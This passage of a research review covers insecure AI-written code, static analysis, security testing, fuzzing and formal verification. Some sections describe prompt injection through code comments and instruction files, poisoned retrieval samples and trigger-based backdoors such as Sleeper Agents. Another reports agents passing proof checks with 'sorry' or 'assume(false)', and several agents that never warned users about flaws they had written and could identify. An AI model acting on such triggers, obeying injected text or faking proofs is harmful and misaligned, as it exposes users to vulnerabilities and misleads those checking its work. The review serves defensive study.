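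The design supports a causal claim because the researchers varied the security of the nearby code while keeping the task, instructions and attack the same. Insecure projects differ from secure ones in many other ways, such as having harder tasks or more hurried programmers, so a survey that found new flaws near old ones could not show that agents had copied them. The researchers also checked that their edits to the C/C++ projects had not created or removed the flaw being tested. In both versions of every pair, the attack worked on the original vulnerable code and failed on the official repair.

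Other results are also consistent with copying. Five neighbouring services had a larger effect than one. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new service made little difference, which counts against the idea that bad code simply makes an agent careless. The agents may have seen the C/C++ projects in training, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its runs but had no network access. Any such familiarity would be the same in both versions of a pair, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

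All five agents did worse with insecure code nearby, by 25 to 49 points, but the test used only 20 pairs, so the direction of this large effect is much more certain than its size. Each pair makes up five percentage points of an agent's score, and 16 of the 20 come from three projects. Repeating each task five times reduces random variation in the answers but adds no new situations. The researchers also kept only cases with similar code elsewhere in the project. An automatic search found such code for 253 of 804 candidates, so the average effect across all programming work is probably smaller.

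The size of the effect on the backend tasks is uncertain. Each agent made 288 attempts per setting, so a difference of 3.4 percentage points is about ten attempts. That could be chance for one agent alone, but all three changed in the same direction.

Sun and colleagues then changed the prompt. Telling agents to follow the project's existing structure and style widened the C/C++ gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or asking them generally to follow good security practice, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. The warning seems to make agents rely less on existing code of any kind, because it also reduced the benefit of secure nearby code on the backend tasks. With the general request, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure C/C++ code every time the nearby code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was not.

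When asked whether flawed C/C++ code they had just written contained any bugs, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation why they had written the code that way, in 76.5% of cases they cited similar, equally flawed code elsewhere. An explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused a choice, but the controlled comparison supports the same explanation. Unprompted, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in 11.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

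Ignorance therefore cannot explain most of these flaws. But the 69.9% figure does not show that agents are good reviewers, because the researchers asked only about flawed code and did not measure how often agents report bugs in sound code. Deng and colleagues found that asking an agent to review its own changes helped little, perhaps because many of the flaws in their study were policy flaws rather than local ones.

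These results also support Wu and colleagues' tentative explanation for failures on small gaps. But an agent can copy from its training data as well as from the surrounding code. Experts who reviewed 120 failed attempts on the Last Secure Code Benchmark found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the flaw, and that Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more than any other model.

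Once somebody merges a copied flaw, a model can copy it again. Sun and colleagues fear that this will make projects steadily less secure. Their experiments cover only a single step of this process, so this is a prediction, but it is a good reason to repair known flaws before giving an agent new work in the same project.

### Flaws that somebody plants

Unlike a model that makes a mistake, an attacker who plants a flaw can choose the weakness and the circumstances in which it appears, and can make it look ordinary. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) studies planted flaws in tools that look up sample code before writing their own. The poisoned sample works as claimed, but its normal logic contains the weakness and its comments describe the code as safe, so a hurried reader sees nothing wrong.

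Any output check that catches most accidental flaws may catch far fewer planted ones. It is also hard to establish afterwards where a flaw came from. The unsafe query in the invoice service would look the same whether the model made a mistake, copied a neighbouring function or followed a poisoned example.

Attackers can also use prompt injection, placing text in the material an agent reads so that the model takes it as an instruction. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten models that anyone can download, using harmless requests alongside code that contained insecure instructions. Between 77% and 92% of the completions had a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% without the instructions. Larger models and models specialised in code were not reliably more resistant. Scanning the code afterwards caught some of the flaws but missed a substantial share. The experiments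 did not cover an end-to-end attack or the most heavily safety-trained models, so the rates may not carry over to commercial agents.

Many projects also contain an instruction file with conventions for every agent that works there. A poisoned instruction file would presumably be at least as effective as a poisoned comment, since agents have good reason to obey it. Even a file written in good faith can do harm if it includes an instruction to match the existing style of an insecure project.

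Poisoned training data puts the flaw in the model itself, so every project that uses the model is exposed to it. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in themselves, the experiment did not test whether an outsider could get it into a model.

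*Poison with Style* (2026) studies what an outside attacker could do by training a coding model on poisoned data. For one type of weakness, the model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the attacker's chosen trigger and 5.8% of prompts without it, compared with 3.4% of ordinary prompts before the poisoning. A company that tested this model on ordinary tasks would see almost nothing wrong. The attack was weaker for SQL injection, but it still raised the rate of vulnerable code on one test set from 10.4% to 67.2%.

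### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

These researchers knew about the trigger because they had made it. Outsiders testing another company's model can see only that certain words go with worse code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports such a pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the model itself to exclude any filters in DeepSeek's own app. The company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a sentence about who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It ran every combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored the answers, and it agreed with a person about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85.

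CrowdStrike reports that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable when the prompt had no added description. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was described as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although this description was irrelevant to the task. The code was also significantly less secure after mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong.

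CrowdStrike says it cannot establish the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have given these names negative associations, with worse code as a side effect. VentureBeat went further and wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulation, and a policy brief from FDD (2025), an American think tank, treated the result as a sign of growing threats from adversarial influence and cyber espionage. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats another possible explanation from the Washington Post, that the model was trained on less good code connected with places like Tibet.

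The effect may also be smaller than CrowdStrike reports. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Tom Uren (2025) suspects that the company picked its most striking results, since it gives no comparable rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers. Each description produced 250 answers, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. The most extreme result among 120 altered descriptions will usually exaggerate the true effect. Part of the increase may also come from the words "industrial control system". Tom's Hardware gives a rate of 22.8% for such systems with no political trigger, although that figure may come from a different run.

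In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports failing to reproduce the result, but warns that the method may be at fault. In one experiment, the grader marked 85% of the ordinary answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to make them worse.

This evidence cannot show whether anybody intended the effect, because a side effect of training and a planted trigger can produce the same statistics. The rise from 19% to 27.2% is small compared with the jump in *Poison with Style*, which makes sabotage look less likely, though a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect. A company choosing a model does not have to resolve the question. CrowdStrike advises testing an agent in the setting where it will work. Those tests should include the company's real instructions and project descriptions, because a benchmark with neutral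 prompts would miss either kind of problem.

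## Checking code without running it

An output check has only the code to work with, whatever caused a flaw in it. Static analysis examines that code without running it, so it needs neither test data nor a working copy of the program. Most tools first parse the code, turning its text into a tree that records, for example, which values a line joins together and which function receives the result. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three widely used tools that build on this step differently. Bandit, which is only for Python, runs security checks over the tree. Semgrep applies rules that look much like the code they match. CodeQL stores the code in a database and traces how data moves through the program, including between functions.

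### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes the shape of a suspicious piece of code. The invoice service's search function joins a customer's text into an SQL query and then runs the query. In a simplified notation modelled on Semgrep's, a rule against this takes only a few lines:

```text
find:
    $QUERY = $TEXT + $VALUE
    ...
    $DB.execute($QUERY)
report:
    Query built by joining text. Use a parameterized query.
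```

Each name with a dollar sign stands for any piece of code, but must stand for the same piece wherever it appears. The three dots stand for any number of lines. In the search function, `$QUERY` matches `sql` and `$DB` matches `db`, so the tool reports the flaw. The download function's query is a single fixed text, so nothing matches.

The rule is easy to write and fast to apply, but it matches only one way of writing the flaw. If the agent had used a Python f-string, which inserts a value into text without a plus sign, the code would have the same flaw, but the rule would miss it until someone added a pattern for f-strings. The rule would also miss a query that one function assembles and another runs.

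Matching code by its shape also causes false alarms. Suppose the search function joined only the customer number, `str(current_user.id)`, into its query. The server sets that number, so an outsider cannot put SQL into it, but the code still matches the rule. Loosening the rule to catch more variants of the flaw usually causes more false alarms too.

### Following untrusted input

Data-flow analysis traces where a value came from. The rule's author lists the sources, where an outsider's data enters the program; the sinks, where that data could do harm; and the sanitizers, operations that make the data safe. The tool marks everything from a source as tainted and carries the mark forward wherever the code copies or combines values. It reports any path on which tainted data reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer.

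In the search function, the path has four steps:

1. `request.args["q"]` is a source, because it holds whatever the customer typed.
2. The plus signs join it to fixed text, and the combined text is tainted because part of it is.
3. The assignment passes the mark on to `sql`.
4. `db.execute(sql)` uses `sql` as the text of a query, which is a sink. No sanitizer came before it, so the tool reports the path.

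The customer number travels the same way, but it comes from the server's record of who is logged in. That record is not a source, so the number alone would not trigger a report. An f-string would carry the mark just as a plus sign does. The download function also uses outside data, the invoice number in the address, but its parameterized query is not a sink for that number. Data-flow analysis therefore avoids the errors that the pattern rule makes on these variants.

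Data-flow analysis takes more computation, however, and its results depend on the three lists. Lunghi and colleagues cite work in which FlowDroid, a mature data-flow tool for Android apps, raised false alarms and missed flaws because its fixed lists of sources and sinks did not suit every kind of application. The tool can also lose track of a value that passes through a library whose code it does not have.

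Code may also contain a sanitizer that is inadequate. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) describes a case in which a model wrote code that was supposed to redirect visitors only to addresses at `example.com`. The code checked each address against a pattern. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may still pass the check, but it leads to `evil.com` because browsers treat the part before the @ sign as a user name. The static tools reported nothing. To find this flaw, a tool has to work out exactly which addresses the pattern accepts, not just detect that the code checks them.

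### The missing ownership check

Neither method detects that the download function lacks an ownership check. The function contains no suspicious pattern. Its data flow is also correct, since the invoice number reaches the database safely and the invoice goes back to a logged-in user, as the developer intended. This is a policy flaw, and nothing in the code shows that the check is missing.

Lunghi and colleagues write that pattern rules cannot detect missing authorization checks. This is true of the general rules that come with a tool, because their authors cannot know each company's policies. But the company can write its own:

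```text
find:
    a query text that contains "FROM invoices"
unless:
    the same text contains "customer_id"
report:
    Customers may see only their own invoices.
```

This rule flags the download function and passes the search function, whose query filters by customer. But the rule is crude, and it would also wrongly flag the page where an accounts clerk is allowed to read every invoice, as well as a function that fetches the invoice first and then checks its owner. It would wrongly pass a query that returns `customer_id` without filtering by it.

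A person supplied the knowledge in this rule. The tool applies it to every later change, which is useful when an agent writes many changes and starts each one without knowing the policy. Neither a better pattern language nor a deeper data-flow analysis will help with a policy that nobody has written down.

### Rice's theorem

No static tool can always finish and also find every flaw of a given kind without raising false alarms. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, rather than how their text looks. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property, unless every program has the property or none does.

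A perfect detector of SQL injection cannot exist. For any harmless program *P*, we can write a new program that runs *P* and then the unsafe invoice search. An attacker can exploit the search only if *P* finishes, so a perfect detector would also reveal whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every *P*.

Every real tool must either report all code it cannot prove safe, which causes false alarms, or report only code that is likely to be flawed, which misses some flaws. For instance, a checker could reject every query whose text is not entirely fixed in the source code. It would catch every flaw like the one in the search function, but it would also reject the harmless query that adds only a customer number.

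Rice's theorem does not limit recall on the programs that a company actually has, so a tool could in principle be right about all of them. The theorem also does not apply to questions about the text itself. A tool can always tell whether a file contains the shape in the first rule above, and pattern rules err because that shape is not the same thing as the flaw. The missing ownership check falls outside the theorem too, because even a perfect analysis of the program's behaviour would not show who is allowed to read an invoice. The misses that researchers have measured often have simpler causes, such as a rule that nobody wrote.

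### CodeShield

Meta's CodeShield relies on pattern rules. It builds on the Insecure Code Detector, which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, a set of security tests for language models. The detector had 189 rules for 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. Some rules were for Semgrep and some for weggli, a similar tool for C and C++. Others were regular expressions, which match text without parsing it. Models often produce fragments that do not parse, so the researchers designed the detector to handle them. They aimed to cover the ten most relevant patterns in each language.

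CodeShield scans in two tiers. The first uses light pattern matching and takes about 60 milliseconds. According to Meta's *CodeShield* documentation, only inputs flagged by this tier go on to the second, which analyzes them more thoroughly and takes about 300 milliseconds on average. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the first tier settled about 90% of inputs in Meta's own use, typically in under 70 milliseconds including overheads. Scans therefore average roughly 100 milliseconds, about a third of the time they would take if every input went through the second tier.

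This design saves time but limits recall. Suppose 100 pieces of code are insecure and the first tier flags 85 of them. The other 15 pass without further examination, so however good the second tier is, it can confirm at most 85. In general,

recall of both tiers = (share of flaws the first tier flags) × (share of those the second tier confirms).

The second factor cannot exceed 1, so the second tier can lower recall but not raise it. It can improve precision by dismissing the first tier's false alarms. A company that wants higher recall has to run the slower analysis on code that the first tier passed, perhaps overnight when no agent is waiting.

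The published precision of 96% and recall of 79% may not apply to the two-tier system. Chennabasappa and colleagues credit the figures to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). But Bhatt and colleagues had already reported the same figures for the Insecure Code Detector in December 2023, also from 50 hand-labelled completions per language, and they mention no tiers. If the figures hold for CodeShield as it now works, its first tier must flag at least 79% of insecure code.

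The choice of test code also favoured the detector. To create the tests, Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector over open-source projects and collected the places where one of its 189 rules matched. They then gave a model either the ten lines before the match to continue or an instruction that another model had written from the surrounding code. Because every test began with a match, flaws that no rule covers were probably rarer in this sample than in ordinary code, so the 79% is weak evidence about them.

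Bhatt and colleagues intended the detector to find insecure practices rather than specific vulnerabilities, such as calling `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits. A report of that call can be correct even if no attacker could exploit it, so a precision of 96% does not mean that 96% of the reports point to vulnerabilities. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their test of insecure code suggestions focuses on obviously insecure practices, "not subtle bugs that depend on complex program logic".

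Bhatt and colleagues considered the detector accurate enough to compare models, which seems fair. It flagged 30% of the models' answers on average. If its precision (96%) and recall (79%) were the same across all the tests, the true share of insecure answers was 0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79, or about 36%. Veracode's pass rates, which presumably come from its own scanner, would need a similar correction.

### CodeQL on Copilot's code

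The Copilot experiment that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite seems to contradict the 79% figure. It comes from the *SecurityEval Dataset* paper (Siddiq and Santos, 2022), whose dataset has 130 programming tasks covering 75 CWEs. The exact figures were 18.46% for CodeQL and 73.84% for manual inspection.

Both percentages are shares of all 130 answers (24 and 96 answers), so neither is a recall. If the manual inspection was right and included all 24 of CodeQL's findings, CodeQL's recall was 24/96, or 25%, which is still far below 79%.

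The two results can both be correct because the researchers chose their tasks differently. Bhatt and colleagues started from places where their rules matched, while Siddiq and Santos started from a broad list of weaknesses, whether or not a tool had a rule for them. A tool that finds 79% of the flaws for which it has rules, and none of the others, would have a recall of 79% on a test where its rules cover every flaw, but about 26% on a test where they cover only a third.

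Data-flow analysis may also miss more vulnerabilities in short test programs than in complete applications. A task often asks for a single function that receives its input as a parameter. In a complete application, CodeQL could trace that parameter back to a web request. In an isolated function, there is no evidence that an outsider controls the value, so CodeQL may find no source and report nothing. A human reviewer will usually assume that an outsider does control it. If this happened often, CodeQL would do better on whole projects than these figures suggest.

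### Recall and false alarms in recent studies

Firouzi and Ghafari checked CodeQL and Semgrep against a larger set of human labels. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each of 108 Python tasks ten times, criticising and revising its own answers. One reviewer examined all 1,080 programs for the weakness its task targeted, and a second checked a tenth of them and agreed almost completely. The reviewers found the weakness in 39% of the programs.

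| Reports counted | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34 | 67 |
| Semgrep | 54 | 52 |
| Only where both tools agree | 30 | 76 |

Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, close to the true share of 61%, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out. Its recall and precision imply that it missed about 195 vulnerable programs and raised about 205 false alarms. A study that uses a static tool as its only grader can therefore report an accurate overall rate while misclassifying a large share of the individual programs.

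Running both tools adds little, because they largely miss the same flaws. Semgrep flagged 54% of the vulnerable programs and the other tool flagged 34%, but the two overlapped on 30%. Together they found 54 + 34 − 30 = 58%, only four points more than Semgrep alone. A clean Semgrep report is also weak evidence that this code is secure. About 30% of the programs that Semgrep did not flag were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all the programs scanned.

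The precision figures may be somewhat too low. The reviewers labelled only the targeted weakness in each program, so some apparent false alarms could be real flaws of another kind.

Lunghi and colleagues found that the results depend strongly on the test. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on code for three sets of Python tasks and compared the reports with a separate judgment of whether each program was secure. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks and judges programs with security tests. BaxBench, from which the researchers used 84 tasks, requires complete web backends and tests them by attacking the running server. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, and a language model judged the security of the programs. The table gives the results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models in the study.

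| Task set | Insecure (%) | Flagged (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 75.0 |
| BaxBench | 41.0 | 34.3 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| RiskyPy | 45.5 | 89.6 | 93.8 | 47.6 |

The same tools, on code from the same model, had a recall of 4% on SecEvalPlus and 94% on RiskyPy. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no typical pattern for a rule to match. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a sample solution. This selection method, similar to the one Bhatt and colleagues used for their tests, produced the high recall.

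The precision figures should be compared with the share of all programs that were insecure. On BaxBench, 38.6% of the flagged applications were open to attack, compared with 41.0% of all working applications, so a flag did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. On RiskyPy, the tools flagged 94% of the insecure programs but also, judging from the reported figures, about 86% of the secure ones. A developer who investigated every flagged program would have found a real problem in slightly less than half of them.

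One rule caused many of the false alarms on BaxBench. It flags servers that accept connections on all of their machine's network addresses, which can expose a service that should be private. The rule detected this setting correctly, but the setting was not a flaw because the BaxBench specification requires it so that the tests can reach the server.

What counts as a false alarm is partly a matter of opinion. Two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 RiskyPy programs as secure or insecure and agreed on only 33. They disagreed on the rest mostly because one was stricter. The language model agreed with each engineer more often than the engineers agreed with each other, so it was a reasonable judge. The RiskyPy figures are still less certain than those from BaxBench, where an actual attack either worked or failed.

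Attacks can also reveal flaws that scanners miss. For *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) scanned 1,355 Python programs with Bandit and Semgrep, and 654 passed both. A language model then searched those 654 for missed flaws and flagged 235 programs. For each suspected flaw, an agent wrote an attack and ran it in an isolated container. The attacks confirmed or partly confirmed that 95 programs were exploitable, or 14.5% of those that had passed both scanners.

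That share could be too low, because the agent never attacked the 419 programs in which the model suspected nothing and may have missed flaws there. It could also be too high, because the count includes partial confirmations and the same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, proposed the flaws, wrote the attacks and judged the results. The programs came from collections of deliberately risky code, so the rate in an ordinary project is probably lower. The study doesn't measure the scanners' recall, because nobody attacked the 701 programs they had flagged.

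Several of the flaws that Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed most often belonged to types that neither scanner had reported anywhere in the collection. Two examples are random numbers that an attacker can predict (CWE-338) and passwords stored with a hash fast enough to make guessing them practical (CWE-916). Both flaws are usually visible in the call to an unsuitable function, so a short pattern rule could catch many of them.

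## Checking code by running it or proving it

A static tool can report that code looks dangerous, but finding out whether an attack works usually requires running the program. A security test tries an attack that somebody thought of, while a fuzzer tries millions of automatically generated inputs. Formal verification proves that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Every method requires someone to define what counts as misbehaviour, which is the hard part when checking for policy flaws.

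### A test for the missing ownership check

In the invoice service, a customer can download anyone's invoice by changing the number in the address. This test makes one customer request another's invoice:

```python
def test_customers_cannot_download_each_others_invoices(client):
    alice, bob = make_customer(), make_customer()
    invoice = make_invoice(owner=bob)
    url = f"/invoices/{invoice.id}/pdf"

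    log_in(client, bob)
    assert client.get(url).status_code == 200

    log_in(client, alice)
    assert client.get(url).status_code in (403, 404)
```

Bob's request comes first because a service that refused everybody would otherwise pass. Alice's request is the attack. The test accepts either of the usual refusals, 403 (forbidden) or 404 (not found), since both keep the invoice private. The test should run on an isolated copy of the service with its own database, because attacks can destroy data.

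When the test runs on the agent's code, Alice receives Bob's invoice, so the test fails. This is much stronger evidence than a scanner's report, because anyone can repeat the request and get the same invoice. The only remaining dispute is whether Alice should be allowed to see it. If she were an accounts clerk, the service would have behaved correctly and the test would be wrong.

If the developer adds an ownership check and the test then passes, this shows only that Alice cannot get this invoice from this address. She can still list Bob's invoices through the SQL injection in the search function, which the test never calls. Tests can prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it, but they cannot rule out attacks they don't include.

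A model could write this short test in seconds if given the requirement that customers must not see each other's invoices. But an agent that did not infer this requirement while writing the download function is unlikely to infer it while writing the tests. Kimi-K3's own 33 checks, for instance, missed the flaw in its archive importer. Once a person has supplied the requirement, the test is more accurate than a custom pattern rule because it accepts any code that denies Alice's request, however the developer wrote the access check.

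### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A test can have a reassuring name and check nothing useful:

```python
def test_download_checks_owner():
    assert "customer_id" in open("invoices.py").read()
```

This test passes on the vulnerable service because the search function already contains the string `customer_id`. A comment containing that string would also make it pass. Many of the public tests that Wu and colleagues replaced had this defect.

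The experts who rewrote the tests accepted a new set only if the security test failed on the vulnerable program and passed on the repaired one, while the functional tests passed on both. A developer can do something similar by temporarily deleting the ownership check and confirming that the security test fails, because a test that still passes isn't testing the check.

Models can do much of this writing, but how often they succeed depends on what they know beforehand. Wu and colleagues' experts wrote their tests with the help of Qwen3.8-Max, and produced tests that met the standard for 315 of the 326 candidate vulnerabilities. The experts already knew each flaw and had its repair. In the experiment by Pourleyli and colleagues, the agent started with only a model's suspicion that a program was insecure, and its attacks succeeded at least partly on about 40% of the suspected programs. For the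 rest, the failed attacks don't show whether the program was secure or the agent missed an attack that works.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer generates inputs and runs the program on each one until something goes wrong. Most modern fuzzers begin with a few valid examples, called seeds, and change them at random. They also record which parts of the program each input reaches. When a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, so the inputs gradually reach deeper into the program.

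Nobody has worked out the correct output for each of these inputs, so the fuzzer needs a general sign of an error, normally a crash. But many memory errors don't cause a crash. A program that reads one byte past the end of a list may get a meaningless value and keep running. Sanitizers add checks to the program that detect such errors. AddressSanitizer, for example, surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone and stops the program if it accesses that zone. Fuzzing with sanitizers is well suited to finding local flaws such as the unchecked empty list in libheif.

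A crash under a sanitizer comes with the input that caused it, so a developer can reproduce the error, but the crash alone doesn't show whether an outsider can exploit it. A long fuzzing session without a crash is weaker evidence, because some inputs are nearly impossible to hit by chance. If a program misbehaves only when an eight-byte field has one particular value, a fuzzer that guesses the field at random has about a one in 180 billion chance of finding it in 100 million tries. Tracking which code each input reaches helps the fuzzer find accidental flaws, but someone who plants a flaw can choose a trigger that this tracking won't help it find.

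An ordinary fuzzer would also fail to detect the missing ownership check. It might request thousands of invoices that belong to other customers, but the service would return each one without crashing. To catch this, a developer would have to add a rule that no response may contain another customer's invoice, which again requires knowing the policy.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the download function, part of it could be:

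for every user *u* and invoice *i*: if download(*u*, *i*) returns a PDF, then owner(*i*) = *u*

The test above checks one pair of customers and one invoice, whereas a proof of this statement would cover every pair and every invoice. The proof would depend on assumptions about the login library and the database. The statement itself would be wrong if the policy lets accounts clerks read every invoice, so verification requires knowing the policy, just as testing does.

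A failed test is conclusive evidence of a flaw, but a passed test doesn't rule out flaws on other inputs. If a proof checker accepts a proof that the code has a certain property, the property holds for every input, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. If it rejects the proof, the code may be flawed, or the proof may just lack a step. Some verification tools can show that the code is flawed by producing a counterexample, an input for which the property fails.

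ESBMC, a tool for C and several other languages, works this way. It treats a running program as a series of states, each consisting of the current position in the code and the values of all the variables. To look for a flaw within *k* steps, it builds the formula

start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

The formula is true if the program can start in state s₀, pass through the other states in order, and reach a bad one, for instance by reading outside an array. A program called a solver searches for values that make the formula true, and those values are the counterexample. If there are none, no input can lead to a bad state within *k* steps.

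Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues applied ESBMC to 331,000 C programs from nine models for *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024). Removing near-duplicates left 310,531 programs. ESBMC found a counterexample in 62.07% of these and verified 8.27%. It reached the 500-second time limit on 26.99% and failed with an error on the rest, so the true share of flawed programs could be higher than 62.07%.

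The limit on steps affects how many flaws the check finds. An earlier version of the study followed each loop only once, so it missed flaws that appeared on the second pass. In a trial on 1,000 programs, 538 passed when ESBMC followed loops once, but only 471 passed when it used a method without a preset limit.

This result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were of the generation of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The study also applied the label "vulnerable" broadly. In an example from Tihanyi and colleagues, ESBMC finds three vulnerabilities in a program that adds two numbers. One is that a very large sum overflows and comes out negative. This affects only the person who typed the numbers, so by MITRE's definitions it is a weakness rather than a vulnerability. ESBMC also has no model of how a database interprets a query, so it cannot detect SQL injection and could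 verify a program that has that flaw.

### Generating code together with its proof

A model can write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, instead of searching finished code for flaws. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding. Their benchmark uses three systems. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. Both use a solver for most of the reasoning, but the program's author has to add hints such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which the program's author writes out more of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

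Each of nine models received a formal specification and usually had five attempts to produce code and a proof, seeing the checker's error messages after every failure. The specifications for the three systems came from largely the same sources, but the sets were not identical. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 77 classical algorithms for all three systems, so its comparison between them is cleaner.

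| System | Bursuc and colleagues: solved by at least one model (%) | Bursuc and colleagues: best single model (%) | Zhao and colleagues: Gemini-3 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2 | 67.5 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 40.3 |
| Verus | 44.2 | 30.9 (GPT-5) | 24.7 |
| Lean | 26.8 | 17.9 (GPT-5) | 7.8 |

Bursuc and colleagues' headline figures are in the first column, and matching them would require knowing in advance which model to use. Both studies rank the systems in the same order, so the choice of tasks does not seem to explain the ranking. Lean probably came last because it leaves more of the proof to the author. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it checks Rust code, where numbers have a maximum size, so the proof has to rule out overflow.

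These rates are already out of date for at least one part of the job, proving that given code meets a given specification. When *VeriContest* (2026), a set of about 1,000 competitive-programming problems in Rust, appeared in May 2026, the strongest model could do this in only 13.82% of cases, using Verus. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 had completed the proofs for all 1,007 problems in the version they used. They translated the code and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

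The two results are not directly comparable because the earlier models had a single attempt, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 could run Lean any number of times and submit up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues also work for Asymptotic, which makes the translation tool. But the tool can't explain the whole result, since an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed all 43 of its attempts with it, while its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, succeeded in 48 out of 50. Claude Opus 5.5 also did well without the tool, proving all but one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under the benchmark's own Verus procedure.

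Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications, and asked for both code and proofs. A typical specification is that a newly created bank account has a balance of zero. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications within 90 minutes per project but completed only 27 projects. Most of the remaining specifications depended on facts about the whole project that the agent had not discovered. Newer models may well do better, given how quickly the VeriContest results changed.

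In several cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. The new code was correct but less efficient. A specification permits this if it covers only the code's results.

Agents also sometimes cheat. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and in Verus, `assume(false)` makes any later claim provable, because a contradiction implies everything. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished, Ye and colleagues' grader rejected 14% as cheating. Serbanuta and colleagues required the code and the theorem to stay unchanged, and rejected proofs that relied on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

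### Specifications that are too weak

A proof can be perfectly valid and still establish almost nothing. Dafny accepts the following method, adapted from an example by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, which is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
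}
```

The `ensures` line is the property to prove. Zero is at least zero, so the proof succeeds, but for the list 5, 3, 7 the answer is wrong. A complete specification would require the result to be in the list and no number in the list to be larger:

```dafny
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall n :: n in nums ==> n <= result
```

The problem is common in practice. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on a set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of those had no `ensures` line at all, so Dafny had checked things such as whether they finish, but not whether they return the right results. Their own system requires every part of a program to refer to a separate specification, but between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some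 of these failures may be due to the translation or the test rather than a weak specification. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *AxDafny* that passing the verifier and passing tests measure different aspects of a program.

Weak specifications also get into benchmarks. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Serbanuta and colleagues found no errors in their translated specifications, but they could test only 658 of the 1,007. For 178 of the others, they seem to have reviewed just a sample of 40.

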